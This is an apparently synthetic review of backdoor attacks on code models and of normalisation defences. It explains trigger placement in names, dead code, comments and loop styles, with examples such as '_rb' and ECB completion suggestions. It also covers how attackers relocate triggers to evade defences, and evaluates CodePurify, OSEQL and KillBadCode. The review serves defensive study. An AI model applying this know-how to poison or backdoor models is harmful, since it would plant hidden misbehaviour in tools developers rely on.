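# Backdoor triggers in code models under formatting and normalisation defences

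## How a trigger can sit in code, and what a normaliser can do to it

A backdoor is behaviour trained into a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. On all other input the model works as expected, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor. The attack began with image classifiers, where a small patch of pixels could serve as the trigger. Since 2020, a growing number of papers have applied it to code models, which are neural networks that read or write source code, for example to complete a half-typed line or flag likely bugs. Developers train these models on code from public repositories and forums where anyone can post, so an attacker can plant altered examples in the training data without access to the model. Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2024), in *Trojans in Large Language Models of Code*, use *trojan* and *backdoor* interchangeably.

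A programmer can write the same program in many ways, and some tools rewrite many of these versions into a single one, called the canonical form. Such a tool is called a normaliser, and it can be an ordinary program or another model. If a trigger lies only in how the code is written, running a normaliser before the model reads the code might remove the trigger without anyone having to find it first.

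A tool that replaces every variable name acts on a trigger hidden in those names whether or not anyone has noticed it. This makes it attractive as a defence, because finding triggers is hard. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) builds a trigger out of variable names that differ from one input to the next. On code summarisation, a standard detector that looks for outliers in a model's internal representations caught 1.42 per cent of these triggers, against 94.71 per cent of triggers that repeat one fixed piece of code.

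### Two examples, and how researchers score an attack

In defect detection, a model classifies a function as "defective" or "non-defective". *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a backdoor for this task with the fragment `_rb` inside a variable name, so that the array `a[]` becomes `a_rb[]`. Some training examples contain the fragment and are labelled "non-defective" whether or not their code is defective. A model trained on this data judges ordinary functions about as well as one trained without the backdoor, but it classifies a defective function as "non-defective" if the function contains `_rb`. Renaming a variable doesn't change what the program does, so the defect remains.

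In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) attacked code completion, which is a generation task. A programmer who encrypts data with the AES cipher has to choose a mode. One mode, ECB, encrypts each block separately, so identical blocks produce identical output and patterns in the data remain visible. The researchers took a completion model based on GPT-2, an early language model, and trained it further on files they had created. This raised the chance that ECB was its top suggestion from 0 to 100 per cent across all repositories. A narrower attack on a single repository raised the chance from 0 to 73 per cent there, while the model almost never put ECB first elsewhere. Such an attack identifies its target by ordinary features of the code, such as a company's copyright line, a developer's name or an import statement like `import sqlparse`. The attacker does not alter the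 victim's file, because the trigger is code that the developer would have written anyway.

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, define a backdoor as a pair of functions, and later papers have kept this definition. The trigger operation t turns a clean input x into a slightly different one, t(x), and the target operation r turns the correct output y into the one the attacker wants. For a model F, the attack success rate is the probability, over the usual distribution of inputs, that F(t(x)) = r(y). In the defect example, r is constant and always returns "non-defective". It can also depend on y, as when a backdoored model that describes code puts "This method is thread safe" in front of an otherwise correct description. Hussain and colleagues add the case where the trigger is already part of the input. The attacker then doesn't need t and only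 has to alter outputs in the training data.

An attack's success rate should be compared with how often an unpoisoned model gives the attacker's answer. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 70.7 and 73.9 per cent for two kinds of inserted statement in defect detection, at a poisoning rate (the share of training examples that the attacker has altered) of 0.1 per cent. Those rates are 14.0 and 18.1 points above those of an unpoisoned model, which has only two labels to choose from and gives the attacker's answer more than half the time. A defence that brought either rate down to about 56 per cent would therefore have removed the backdoor's whole effect.

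### The layers of code

Lee and colleagues say a trigger in code must meet three requirements if the altered examples are to survive collection and review: the program must still compile, it must behave as before, and the pattern must be rare enough that ordinary code does not activate the backdoor. A trigger can still occupy many places in a program, which are easiest to sort by depth.

A trigger can sit at the surface of the code, in characters and layout such as spaces, tabs, line breaks and the position of a brace. Compilers ignore nearly all of these, though Python's indentation is a familiar exception. A trigger can also sit in comments, which a compiler discards but a model may not. Schuster and colleagues attacked two completion models, one of which was built on GPT-2 and reads raw text, including comments. The other, Pythia, reads the syntax tree, which is the tree of statements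 and expressions that a parser builds from the code. Pythia therefore ignores comments, because the parser has already removed them as a normaliser would.

A trigger can sit in identifiers (the names of variables and functions), either as a fixed fragment such as `_rb` or as names fitted to each input, as in the attack by Yang and colleagues. It can also sit in dead code, which never runs or changes nothing, such as a print statement under a condition that is always false. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi tried one fixed piece of dead code and pieces drawn at random from a small grammar. The random pieces worked almost as well, so a model evidently does not need the same characters each time. An attacker can also spread one trigger over several layers of the code. *AKRASIA* (2026) describes a "bimodal" trigger made of a comment and a piece of dead code, which sets off the backdoor only when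 both are present.

All of these except layout are inserted triggers, which add something to the code. An attacker can also insert nothing and instead swap a common way of writing code for a rare equivalent. This is a style trigger, and so is a trigger in layout. Ye and colleagues catalogue 25 such patterns in nine types for C, C++ and Java. A counter can go up by `i++`, `++i`, `i=i+1` or `i+=1`; a loop can use `for`, `while` or `do-while`; a `for` loop can state its condition in the header or leave the header empty and test the condition inside the body. In C code from The Stack, a very large collection of public source code, they found the standard header in 27.92 per cent of examples and the empty header in 1.71 per cent. Expressions also have equivalent forms, such as `20` and `(4+6)*2`.

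At the deepest level, a trigger sits in a program's content, meaning the libraries it imports, the functions it calls and the task it performs. The encryption call in the completion example is a trigger of this kind. It fits poorly into Lee and colleagues' list because the attacker does not transform the victim's code and the trigger is something that many programs do.

Normalisers differ in how far down they reach.

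| Normaliser | What it changes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Formatter (Black and YAPF for Python, clang-format for C and C++) | Spacing, line breaks, position of braces; sometimes the order of imports and similar declarations | Wording of comments, names, dead code, loop forms, content |
| Comment stripping | Comments | All code that compiles |
| Consistent renaming | Names that the program itself defines, wherever they occur | Comments, structure, names from outside libraries |
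| Dead-code removal | Code that an analysis can prove useless | Dead code beyond the reach of the analysis, and all live code |
| Syntax-tree rewriting | Statement and loop forms for which it has a rule; layout too, if it prints the code afresh from the tree | Forms without a rule, content |
| Rewriting by a language model | Potentially every layer | Hard to predict; it may also change behaviour by mistake |

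A formatter can give the same program different layouts depending on how it was originally written. Black mostly ignores earlier formatting, but it respects certain trailing commas and existing newlines, and it skips any block the programmer has marked off with a special comment. It also leaves the contents of comments unchanged. A defender who wants a fixed layout should therefore strip the comments before formatting. The canonical layout also depends on the formatter's settings. LLVM's *Clang-Format Style Options*, the manual page for clang-format, shows one configuration close to the style of the Linux kernel, with tabs eight columns wide, and another close to Visual Studio's default, with four spaces and every opening brace on its own line.

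As a safety measure, Black checks that the reformatted code still has a syntax tree effectively equivalent to the original. Programmers take this to mean that Black will not break their code. The check also sets the limits of Black as a defence, because any trigger in the syntax tree survives reformatting unchanged.

### Erased, passed through, installed

The following notation is introduced here and is not taken from the works discussed. Let n be the normaliser and, as before, t the trigger operation and x a clean input. A program *carries* the trigger if it contains the pattern that sets off the backdoor.

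- n **erases** the trigger if n(t(x)) = n(x). The triggered and the clean program come out the same.
- The trigger **passes through** if n(t(x)) still carries it.
- n **installs** the trigger if n(x) carries it although x did not.

These conditions can hold together. Suppose n rewrites every loop into the form an attacker chose as the trigger. Then n(t(x)) and n(x) are the same program, which counts as erasure, but that program carries the trigger. The trigger has therefore passed through n, and n has also installed it in the clean code. A defender wants n to achieve erasure without installing the trigger in clean code.

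The conditions do not cover every case. A normaliser can damage the trigger pattern but leave a residue, so that n(t(x)) no longer carries the full trigger but still differs from n(x). This would happen if dead-code removal deleted the body of a false condition but left the condition itself. Only a test of the model can show whether it still reacts to the residue. Hussain and colleagues conjecture, without testing it, that training examples containing only part of a trigger may still teach a model to respond to the whole, since some code models barely react when random statements are removed from their input. The disruption rate, the share of triggered inputs in which a normaliser changed the trigger pattern, does not measure the model's reaction. It counts every changed pattern, whether or not a residue remains, and is calculated without running the backdoored model.

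### One function through three tools

The C function below counts the negative numbers in an array. It has a cramped layout, a name containing `_rb`, and a loop with an empty header.

```c
int count_neg(int *v_rb,int n){
int c=0; int i=0;
for(;;){ if(i>=n) break;
if(v_rb[i]<0) c++;
i++; }
return c; }
```

A formatter evens out the spacing and gives each statement its own line. The name and the loop pass through.

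```c
int count_neg(int *v_rb, int n) {
  int c = 0;
  int i = 0;
  for (;;) {
    if (i >= n)
      break;
    if (v_rb[i] < 0)
      c++;
    i++;
  }
  return c;
}
```

A renamer then replaces the names with numbered ones in order of appearance, which removes the fragment but leaves the loop. In a real project, it would also have to change every caller of the function.

```c
int f0(int *v0, int v1) {
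  int v2 = 0;
  int v3 = 0;
  for (;;) {
    if (v3 >= v1)
      break;
    if (v0[v3] < 0)
      v2++;
    v3++;
  }
  return v2;
}
```

Last comes a rewriter that works on the syntax tree and has a rule for this kind of loop.

```c
int f0(int *v0, int v1) {
  int v2 = 0;
  for (int v3 = 0; v3 < v1; v3++) {
    if (v0[v3] < 0)
      v2++;
  }
  return v2;
}
```

The same three steps produce exactly this text from a plainly written version of the function, with `for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)` as the loop header and the same `if` between the braces. So n(t(x)) = n(x), and because the result has the common loop form, the tools have not added a trigger. If the rewriter's designer had chosen the empty header as the standard, the same tools would have put it into every clean function.

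The loop rule also needs care. If the body contained a `continue` statement, it would skip the increment in the original loop but not in the rewritten one, which would change the program's behaviour. If later code used the counter, its declaration could not move into the header. A careful rewriter checks for both cases and leaves the loop unchanged if it finds either, so the trigger remains in those functions.

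### Before training, or before use

A developer can apply the normaliser n to the training data before training the model, or to the inputs of a model already in service, with quite different effects. Yang and colleagues identify both as places for a defence.

If n is applied to the training data and erases the trigger from the poisoned examples without adding it to others, the model trains on clean-looking code with wrong labels. At a low poisoning rate, this adds a little label noise with no pattern linking the mislabelled examples, so no backdoor should form. If n instead adds the trigger to every example, the trigger no longer distinguishes poisoned examples from clean ones. In theory this should weaken the backdoor, but that needs to be tested. A model trained only on canonical code will also receive unfamiliar code in use unless its inputs go through n too.

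Now suppose the model already has the backdoor, perhaps because someone downloaded it from a public hub. Normalising its inputs changes the attack success rate to the probability that F(n(t(x))) = r(y). Erasure stops the trigger from reaching the model but leaves the backdoor in place, so the attack still works on any input that bypasses the normaliser. Installation is more serious than in training, because it adds the trigger to every clean input the backdoored model receives. Measuring that harm requires counting how often F(n(x)) = r(y), which the ordinary success rate does not include.

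The evidence often mixes these settings. Ye and colleagues describe forcing one style on all examples before training. For rewriting by language models, they report how often the trigger pattern changed but give no success rate. Applying a figure from one setting to the other requires justification.

Normalisation is also an alternative to defences that try to single out the trigger. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) tests several of these defences against "natural" backdoors, as distinct from injected ones. They include filters that discard suspicious examples before training, a training method meant to prevent overfitting to triggers, and CodePurify, which scores parts of an input and repairs the suspect ones with a language model. Most did not consistently stop the natural backdoors. In the notation above, x may carry a trigger before anyone applies a t.

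### The next attacker

Erasing a trigger t with a normaliser n protects only against an attacker who has already committed to t. Another attacker can read n's documentation and choose a trigger in a layer that n does not normalise, which the following sections call relocation. Relocation is already visible in the design of published attacks. Ye and colleagues require their triggers to survive formatters such as Black and Prettier, so they rule out whitespace and line breaks. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) instead use a formatter's own output as the trigger.

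Moving a trigger to a different layer of the code can make it less effective. In defect detection at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, the style triggers of Ye and colleagues succeeded on 70.46 per cent of triggered inputs, against 99.78 per cent for inserted dead code. At a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, the figures were 95.50 and 99.70 per cent. A normaliser that only drives attackers out of the easy layers may therefore force them to poison more examples, which takes more effort and increases the risk of detection. Evaluations of any normaliser should therefore measure both its effect on a fixed trigger and how much it hinders an attacker who knows about it.

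### Why no normaliser reaches everything

No normaliser can remove all stylistic variation from code while keeping programs that behave differently distinct. It would have to map all programs with the same behaviour to one form, and programs with different behaviour to different forms. (Without the second requirement, it could replace every program with the empty one.) Such a normaliser would let anyone decide whether two programs are equivalent by normalising both and comparing the texts, and therefore whether an arbitrary program ever halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this.

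Program equivalence is undecidable because a general test for it would also solve the halting problem. Take any program P. Let A be a program that reads a number k and returns 0. Let B be a program that reads k, runs P for k steps, and returns 1 if P has halted by then and 0 otherwise. Both A and B always finish, and they are equivalent exactly when P never halts.

The theorem concerns all programs at once, so it is still feasible to build a tool that unifies a limited set of variants, such as most of the 25 patterns of Ye and colleagues. Every behaviour-preserving normaliser must leave some equivalent programs apart, but these may be contrived programs that no attacker could pass off as normal code. Normalisers reach practical limits much sooner. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi point out that the clang compiler, at its highest optimisation level, cannot detect that `sin(x) < -2` is always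 false, although a sine never falls below −1. JBMC, a verification tool for Java, also fails to prove it. Dead code behind such a condition therefore survives the tools that should delete it.

A perfect normaliser would erase every trigger for which t(x) behaves like x. But its canonical form would still have to use some loop style, and a model already backdoored on that style would misbehave on every input. The normaliser would also have to preserve what the program does, and that can itself be the trigger. If a completion model suggests ECB wherever code sets up AES, the trigger is the task, which no faithful rewriting can remove. The targeted attacks of Schuster and colleagues include some triggers that a normaliser can remove and others that it must keep. Stripping comments deletes a company's copyright notice. But nearly all the files of vj4, a platform for programming contests, import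 a module called vj4, and the files that use this module will not run without the import.

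## Removing inserted names, comments and dead code

Inserted triggers should be the easiest kind to remove, because the program works without them. They include dead code, fixed fragments such as `_rb`, and the varying names used in AFRAIDOOR, an attack by Yang and colleagues. For each input, an optimiser searches for names likely to push a model towards the attacker's answer.

In principle, dead-code removal counters the first of these, and consistent renaming counters the other two. Renaming turns both `buffer_rb` and an AFRAIDOOR name into `v0`, so how cleverly the attacker chose the name doesn't matter. Comment stripping is even simpler, although Python docstrings need a separate rule because the parser treats them as strings.

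A renamer that processes one function at a time cannot safely rename a structure field or a library call defined elsewhere, and the usual analyses don't detect dead code behind a condition like `sin(x) < -2`. Renaming also discards information, because replacing `password_length` with `v0` removes a clue to what the function does.

CodePurify, OSEQL and KillBadCode instead search for the part of the code that looks like a trigger and act only on that part. Their evaluations include other search-based methods but no plain renamer or dead-code remover, so they don't show whether these simpler tools would have done as well.

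### How CodePurify finds and replaces a trigger

*CodePurify* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that cleans inputs before they reach a model that may already have a backdoor. The defender must be able to query the model and should ideally have some clean, correctly labelled code, but needs no knowledge of the trigger.

CodePurify first parses the input and lists its identifiers and statements. For each one, it makes a copy of the program with that element replaced by placeholders. It replaces every occurrence of an identifier, and everything in a statement except the language's reserved words. It treats a multi-line `if` or `for` as a single statement.

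The suspect model then reads the original program X and gives an answer Y with some confidence, M(X)[Y]. It also reads each copy X_i, and CodePurify records how confident the model still is in the same answer Y. The suspicion score of element i is the size of the change:

I_i = |M(X)[Y] − M(X_i)[Y]|

For tasks where the model writes code, the confidence is an average over the tokens of its output.

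In one example from the paper, an attacker has added a dead statement to a defective C function. Hiding that statement changes the model's confidence by 0.68 and flips its answer, while hiding any other statement has almost no effect. In the clean version of the function, hiding almost any statement makes a noticeable difference. CodePurify uses this contrast to decide whether an input contains a trigger at all. It converts the scores into shares that add up to 1 and computes their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

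P_i = exp(I_i) / Σ_j exp(I_j)

H = −Σ_i P_i log P_i

High entropy means that many elements matter, so CodePurify leaves the program unchanged. If the entropy falls below a threshold, it treats the highest-scoring element as the trigger. CodeBERT, a model trained to fill gaps in code, then replaces the placeholders with something that fits the context, and the repaired program goes to the suspect model.

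The published formula cannot work quite as described. Suppose a poisoned function has six elements, one with a score of 0.68 and five with scores of 0. Its entropy, in natural logarithms, is 1.75, compared with 1.79 for six equal scores. A clean function with five elements has an entropy of at most 1.61, so it would look more suspicious than the poisoned one. Mu and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.1 when no clean samples are available for tuning, yet no function with two or more elements can score below 0.58. They also report that clean accuracy rises with the threshold, although under their rule a higher threshold sends more clean code for repair. The software behind the results probably scales the scores or defines the threshold differently.

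### What CodePurify achieved

Mu and colleagues evaluated defect detection, clone detection (deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing) and program repair. They used four attacks, three that insert dead code and one that inserts a fixed fragment into identifiers, at poisoning rates of 1 and 5 per cent. They did not include AFRAIDOOR. The table gives averages over the eight combinations of attack and poisoning rate. Clean performance is accuracy for the first two tasks and BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference answer, for program repair.

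| Task | Model | Attack success without and with CodePurify (%) | Clean performance without and with CodePurify (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | CodeBERT | 99.92 → 44.24 | 62.52 → 62.29 |
| Defect detection | CodeT5 | 99.10 → 4.32 | 60.54 → 59.56 |
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 100 → 17.98 | 96.93 → 96.62 |
| Clone detection | CodeT5 | 100 → 16.86 | 97.31 → 95.82 |
| Program repair | CodeBERT | 99.53 → 2.39 | 83.29 → 83.14 |
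| Program repair | CodeT5 | 98.97 → 2.56 | 83.59 → 83.45 |

The clearest evidence comes from program repair, where the attacker's target was an infinite loop. An unpoisoned model would hardly ever write one as a repair, so nearly all of the fall in the attack's success rate, from about 99 to about 2.5 per cent, is a real reduction in the backdoor's effect.

The defect-detection figures are harder to interpret because an unpoisoned model also classifies many defective functions as sound. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, the unpoisoned model output the attacker's target label more than half the time, so much of CodeBERT's remaining 44.24 per cent attack success rate may be ordinary error.

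CodeT5's 4.32 per cent looks much better but is suspiciously low. The defended model misclassified about 40 per cent of clean functions. If it missed only 4 per cent of the defective ones, it would have to label about seven in ten sound ones defective. Alternatively, the repair itself may change the answer. CodePurify replaces the element on which the model's answer depends most, and every triggered function in this test is defective, so changing the model's answer makes it correct. Without the success rate for an unpoisoned model, we cannot tell which explanation is right.

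The problem is milder in clone detection. Only 1,329 of the 10,000 test pairs are clones, so a model with 97 per cent accuracy could still miss more than a fifth of the clones.

### OSEQL: removing one line at a time

OSEQL is an older and simpler search, introduced by Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2023) in *Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code*. It deletes each line of a program in turn and runs the suspect model on every shortened version. It then uses standard statistical tests to find lines whose removal produces an unusual result, discards any whose removal leaves the model's answer unchanged, and reports the remaining line with the largest effect. A person then checks whether that line is dead code.

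OSEQL's reported average F1 score, which combines the share of triggered inputs found with the share of alarms that are correct, is 77.5 per cent. The two shares can differ widely. In one defect-detection test on CodeBERT, OSEQL found 441 of 442 triggered inputs but also raised an alarm on 266 of 448 clean ones. Nearly half the inputs in this test carried a trigger. If only one in a thousand did, the same error rates would give about 600 false alarms for every correct one.

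In the C code, 39 per cent of the false alarms pointed to a line containing only a curly brace, because removing the brace breaks the syntax. Ignoring those lines raised the average F1 for defect detection from 74 to 81.9 per cent. In clone detection, where braces rarely caused the false alarms, OSEQL flagged about three-quarters of the clean inputs.

Hussain and colleagues tested only single lines of dead code, such as the unused declaration `int capacity = 5333;`. A conventional dead-code remover would delete that line without querying the model or flagging the rest of the function. OSEQL is more useful against dead code that such a tool cannot prove is dead.

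Mu and colleagues later ran OSEQL on a wider set of attacks. Attack success with the identifier trigger stayed between 89 and 99 per cent, as one would expect, because OSEQL removes one line and the name may occur on several. Even with dead code in clone detection, attack success ranged from 10 to 76 per cent. Mu and colleagues designed a competing method, and they applied OSEQL automatically, without the human check.

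### KillBadCode: filtering the training data

KillBadCode works before training. It relies on the observation that programmers write repetitive code, so even a simple statistical model can predict much of it, and an inserted trigger makes the code less predictable. *A Lightweight Defense against Code Poisoning Attacks Based on Code Naturalness* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an extended version called DetBadCode.

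The defender trains a 4-gram model, which predicts each token from the three before it, on a small amount of clean code. This model assigns every example s in the suspect data a cross-entropy H(s), which is higher the more surprising the code is. DetBadCode then deletes each token in turn and notes whether the rest becomes less surprising. For every distinct token t, it adds up the improvements across the whole dataset:

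Δ(t) = Σ_s max(0, H(s) − H(s without t))

DetBadCode treats the tokens with the largest totals as suspects. It uses totals because a single example can be misleading. In one case, deleting the harmless token `hex` helped more than deleting the trigger `rb`, but `rb` had a far larger total over the full dataset. DetBadCode then drops suspects that are about equally common under every label, and keeps examples in which the suspect tokens are necessary to the program. It discards the other examples that contain suspects, since deleting only the trigger would leave the attacker's wrong label in the data.

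Larger models did worse at this task. On defect-detection data poisoned with `rb`, the 4-gram model and CodeLlama, a large language model for code, both caught every poisoned example, but the 4-gram model wrongly flagged 3.81 per cent of clean examples and CodeLlama flagged 92.87 per cent. Yuan and colleagues explain that a large model uses the whole context, so one odd token hardly affects its predictions, whereas a 4-gram model uses only the nearby tokens.

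Across 20 combinations of task and attack, DetBadCode found all the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 8.30 per cent of the clean ones on average. At that rate, removing 218 poisoned examples from a training set of 21,854 would also remove about 1,800 clean ones. A defender with plenty of data may accept this. All the attacks in the test inserted something into the code, and the test again did not include AFRAIDOOR.

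### Searching for a part, or rewriting the whole

A search changes little in clean code, which is its main advantage over blanket normalisation, which applies the same rules to every input. Mu and colleagues measured the difference by switching off CodePurify's entropy test, so that it replaced the most influential element in every program. Its defence improved slightly, but in program repair the average BLEU score on clean code fell by 25 per cent for CodeBERT and 32 per cent for CodeT5. These results show how much altering every input can reduce performance on clean code when only a few inputs contain a trigger. The figures do not apply to a renamer that preserves behaviour, because it would do a different kind of damage.

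A normaliser needs no threshold and does not depend on how the suspect model reacts. A search such as CodePurify works only if the trigger fits into one of the units it examines. Without identifier hiding, CodePurify was almost useless against identifier triggers, and without statement hiding it did much worse against dead code.

AFRAIDOOR could still succeed with both switched on. If several names together form the trigger, hiding one of them may change little, and the scores will be spread out as they are in clean code. KillBadCode also adds up its scores for identical tokens, but AFRAIDOOR's names differ from one input to the next. Consistent renaming avoids both problems.

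Deleting code cannot safely remove a style trigger, because the program needs every part of it. The function `count_neg` shown earlier has a `for (;;)` loop with its exit test inside the body. Deleting the test makes the loop run past the end of the array, and deleting the loop stops the function from counting. The trigger is the choice of this form over an equivalent one, so a tool has to substitute the other form to remove it. CodePurify does substitute code, but it uses CodeBERT to fill the gap with likely tokens, which may change what the program does. CodePurify also repairs only one element, while the style may recur throughout the function. Discarding examples, as KillBadCode does, does not help either, because tokens such as `for` and `;` occur in nearly all C code.

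### Triggers that survive a partial change

Changing an inserted trigger may not be enough to disable it. A July 2026 preprint, not peer-reviewed, describes 61 variants of the 350-million-parameter code model CodeGen-350M, nearly all of them deliberately poisoned. One trigger was an assertion that is always true. Rewording the assertion's message had no effect on attack success, which stayed between 52 and 55 per cent. Replacing `True` with the equivalent `1==1` reduced it only to 46 per cent. The model had evidently learned something broader than the exact text, so a normaliser that tidies such a statement without deleting it would leave most of the backdoor's effect intact.

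Comment triggers also sometimes worked when reworded. In models trained on a terse comment at a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, the original comments activated the backdoor in about 90 per cent of cases. An English paraphrase absent from the training data activated it in 14.5 to 22 per cent, compared with a false-alarm rate of roughly 2 per cent on clean code. Paraphrasing therefore weakened the trigger, but stripping the comment would remove it.

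The evidence is thin because it covers only one small model and one programming language, and some of the numbers are inconsistent. The listed configurations add up to 51 models, not the reported 61. A model trained on a renamed-function trigger has a success rate on that trigger of 55.5 per cent in one table and 5 per cent in another.

### Backdoors that nobody inserted

*Securing Code Understanding* later tested CodePurify and KillBadCode on triggers that no attacker had planted. The researchers took models trained normally on clean data and used an optimiser to search for names that push them towards a chosen wrong answer. They found such "natural" triggers for every model they examined, although many were weak. In defect detection, the average success rate ranged from 6.4 per cent for CodeT5 to 68.1 per cent for UniXcoder, another code model. These rates count only inputs on which the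 model changed its answer to the target, so they exclude the ordinary errors that affect the CodePurify results.

The triggers seem to come partly from accidental patterns in the training data. For code search, one five-word trigger contained `filename`, a word unusually common in code whose description mentions files. Removing that word made the trigger much weaker, while removing any of the other four generally made little difference. Retraining CodeBERT with other settings, such as a different learning rate or batch size, hardly affected its natural backdoor in defect detection.

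| Defence | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 6.4 | 68.1 |
| KillBadCode | 43.6 | 4.3 | 62.5 |
| CodePurify | 15.4 | 4.6 | 29.1 |
| Unlearning | 1.9 | 5.7 | 1.2 |

The table shows the percentage success rate of natural triggers in defect detection. KillBadCode made little difference, as expected, since the data contained no poisoned examples to discard. CodePurify more than halved the rate for the two vulnerable models but left UniXcoder at 29.1 per cent. Only unlearning, which adjusts the model's weights until triggers already found stop working, brought the rate close to zero for both. In code search, unlearning also made the triggers nearly ineffective, but it lowered the standard measure of search quality by 2.5 to 4.6 points. The researchers found the test triggers with the same kind of optimiser that this unlearning method uses, so triggers that the optimiser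 misses might still work.

Consistent renaming would remove some of the published name-based triggers but not others. In one example, changing a parameter from `path` to `filename` moved a piece of insecure code from sixth to second place in the search results, and a renamer would erase that difference. Another trigger replaces a field of a device structure defined outside the function, and a third is inside a quoted string used as a dictionary key. A renamer that must preserve the program's behaviour could not change either of those names.

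## Forcing one coding style on all examples

Deleting code cannot safely remove a style trigger, but a defender can choose one form for each kind of construct and rewrite every example to match. Ye and colleagues tested this defence, which they call stylistic pattern unification, against their own attack. At a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, the defence cut attack success from 89 to 7 per cent, left it almost unchanged, or raised it to 99 per cent, depending on the form they imposed. The fall to 7 per cent is probably real, but the rise to 99 per cent does not fit the procedure they describe.

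### Equivalent patterns and how well they work as triggers

In the catalogue of Ye and colleagues, patterns of the same type can usually replace one another. Increments such as `i++` and `i=i+1` make up one type, and the headers of a `for` loop make up another, with three forms:

```c
/* standard header */
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) { work(i); }

/* empty header */
i = 0;
for (;;) { if (i >= n) break; work(i); i++; }

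/* header without a condition */
for (i = 0; ; i++) { if (i >= n) break; work(i); }
```

The header without a condition occurs in 0.30 per cent of the C examples from The Stack, against 1.71 per cent for the empty header. Ye and colleagues call this share the pattern's prevalence. It matters because a model can link a pattern to the attacker's label only if the pattern seldom occurs alongside correct labels. The published shares are rough, since the figure for `for` loops of any kind (21.24 per cent) is lower than the figure for the standard header alone (27.92 per cent).

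The unification test uses a 125-million-parameter CodeBERT model fine-tuned to detect defects. *Devign* (2019) introduced the dataset, which contains manually labelled C functions from large open-source projects such as the Linux kernel and FFmpeg. Ye and colleagues used 27,318 functions, four-fifths of them for training and a tenth for testing. The attacker's target label is again "non-defective".

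Without any defence, style triggers worked on all four main tasks. The table shows the attack success rates for CodeBERT in per cent.

| Task | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 93.72 | 98.86 | 99.45 |
| Defect detection | 70.46 | 93.17 | 95.50 |
| Translation from Java to C# | 78.31 | 96.24 | 97.17 |
| Code repair | 97.65 | 99.68 | 98.68 |

Larger models resisted the attack no better. At a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, the attack success rate ranged from 92.31 to 99.93 per cent across the same tasks for CodeT5 and StarCoder, which has 3 billion parameters.

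Detection also worked poorly on style triggers. Four automated detectors found on average 18.39 per cent of the style-triggered examples on CodeT5 and 21.14 per cent on StarCoder, but more than half of the examples with inserted triggers. Human reviewers, in two groups of ten, caught 42 and 50 per cent of the style-triggered examples, compared with 92 and 100 per cent of those with dead code.

### Four possible relations between rule and trigger

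If the trigger is the empty header, the defender might impose a rival pattern of the same type, such as the header without a condition. This removes every empty header, and Ye and colleagues expect the attack to fail. They expect no effect if the defender imposes a pattern of another type. If the defender happens to impose the empty header itself, clean functions acquire the trigger, and Ye and colleagues expect a stronger attack. The overlap can also be partial, when the trigger combines several patterns and the defender's rules cover only some of them.

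The next table gives their results for the first three cases, with the empty header as the trigger. Each cell lists the figures for poisoning rates of 1, 5 and 10 per cent.

| Imposed pattern | Attack success (%) | Accuracy on clean code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.32 / 89.09 / 93.72 | 62.88 / 62.06 / 62.85 |
| Header without a condition (rival) | 5.21 / 7.15 / 8.99 | 63.50 / 63.45 / 63.40 |
| `while` loop (treated as another type) | 86.15 / 88.95 / 93.60 | 62.85 / 62.01 / 62.80 |
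| Empty header (the trigger) | 96.55 / 99.23 / 99.98 | 62.51 / 61.75 / 61.23 |

With the rival pattern imposed, accuracy was close to the 63.61 per cent of a model trained on clean data. Imposing the trigger lowered accuracy, most clearly at the highest poisoning rate. But the differences are small, and on a test set of about 2,730 functions, chance alone gives each accuracy figure a standard error of about 0.9 points, so they are weak evidence of which defence lowers accuracy more.

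The result for the rival pattern is as expected when the poisoned examples no longer share a trigger. Its success rate still rises from 5.21 to 8.99 per cent as the poisoning rate increases, but the growing number of wrong labels could explain this even if no trigger survives.

### Why imposing the trigger should not help the attacker

Ye and colleagues say that the defender transforms all examples "before using them for training purposes", but they don't say whether the test inputs were transformed the same way. This matters most when the defender's transformation introduces the trigger.

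If 50 of 1,000 training functions are poisoned and the empty header is as rare in the other 950 as in The Stack, about 16 of those 950 contain it, and perhaps half of those 16 are non-defective. Then 58 of the 66 functions with an empty header (88 per cent) are labelled "non-defective", which makes the header a strong clue to the attacker's label.

Now suppose that 300 of the 1,000 functions contain a `for` loop, including the 50 poisoned ones, and that the defender gives all these loops an empty header. Half of the 250 unpoisoned functions are sound, so together with the 50 poisoned ones, 175 of the 300 are labelled "non-defective". That is 58 per cent, only slightly more than among functions in general. The empty header is now much less predictive of the label, so training on this data should weaken the backdoor.

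Another experiment by Ye and colleagues supports this reasoning. They held the poisoning rate constant and varied how often two naming patterns occurred in the unpoisoned training data: names with underscores between words, such as `my_name`, and names that begin with an underscore, such as `_myname`. Attack success fell as the patterns became more common, averaging below 50 per cent when they occurred in 60 per cent of the unpoisoned data.

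The two experiments are not strictly comparable, because almost every function contains names but only some contain a `for` loop. Imposing the empty loop header might therefore raise its prevalence to about 30 per cent, well short of 60. This lower prevalence could explain a smaller fall in attack success, but not a rise from 89.09 to 99.23 per cent.

Applying the rule somewhere else does not resolve the conflict either.

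| Where the defender imposes the trigger | Expected attack success | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training data only | Falls, because the trigger is a weak clue | Changes little |
| Inputs to a model that already has the backdoor | Stays near 89%, because triggered inputs already have the pattern | Falls, because clean loops now set off the backdoor |
| Training data and inputs | Falls, because triggered and clean loops look the same | Changes little |
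| Reported result at 5% poisoning | Rises to 99.23% | Falls from 62.06 to 61.75% |

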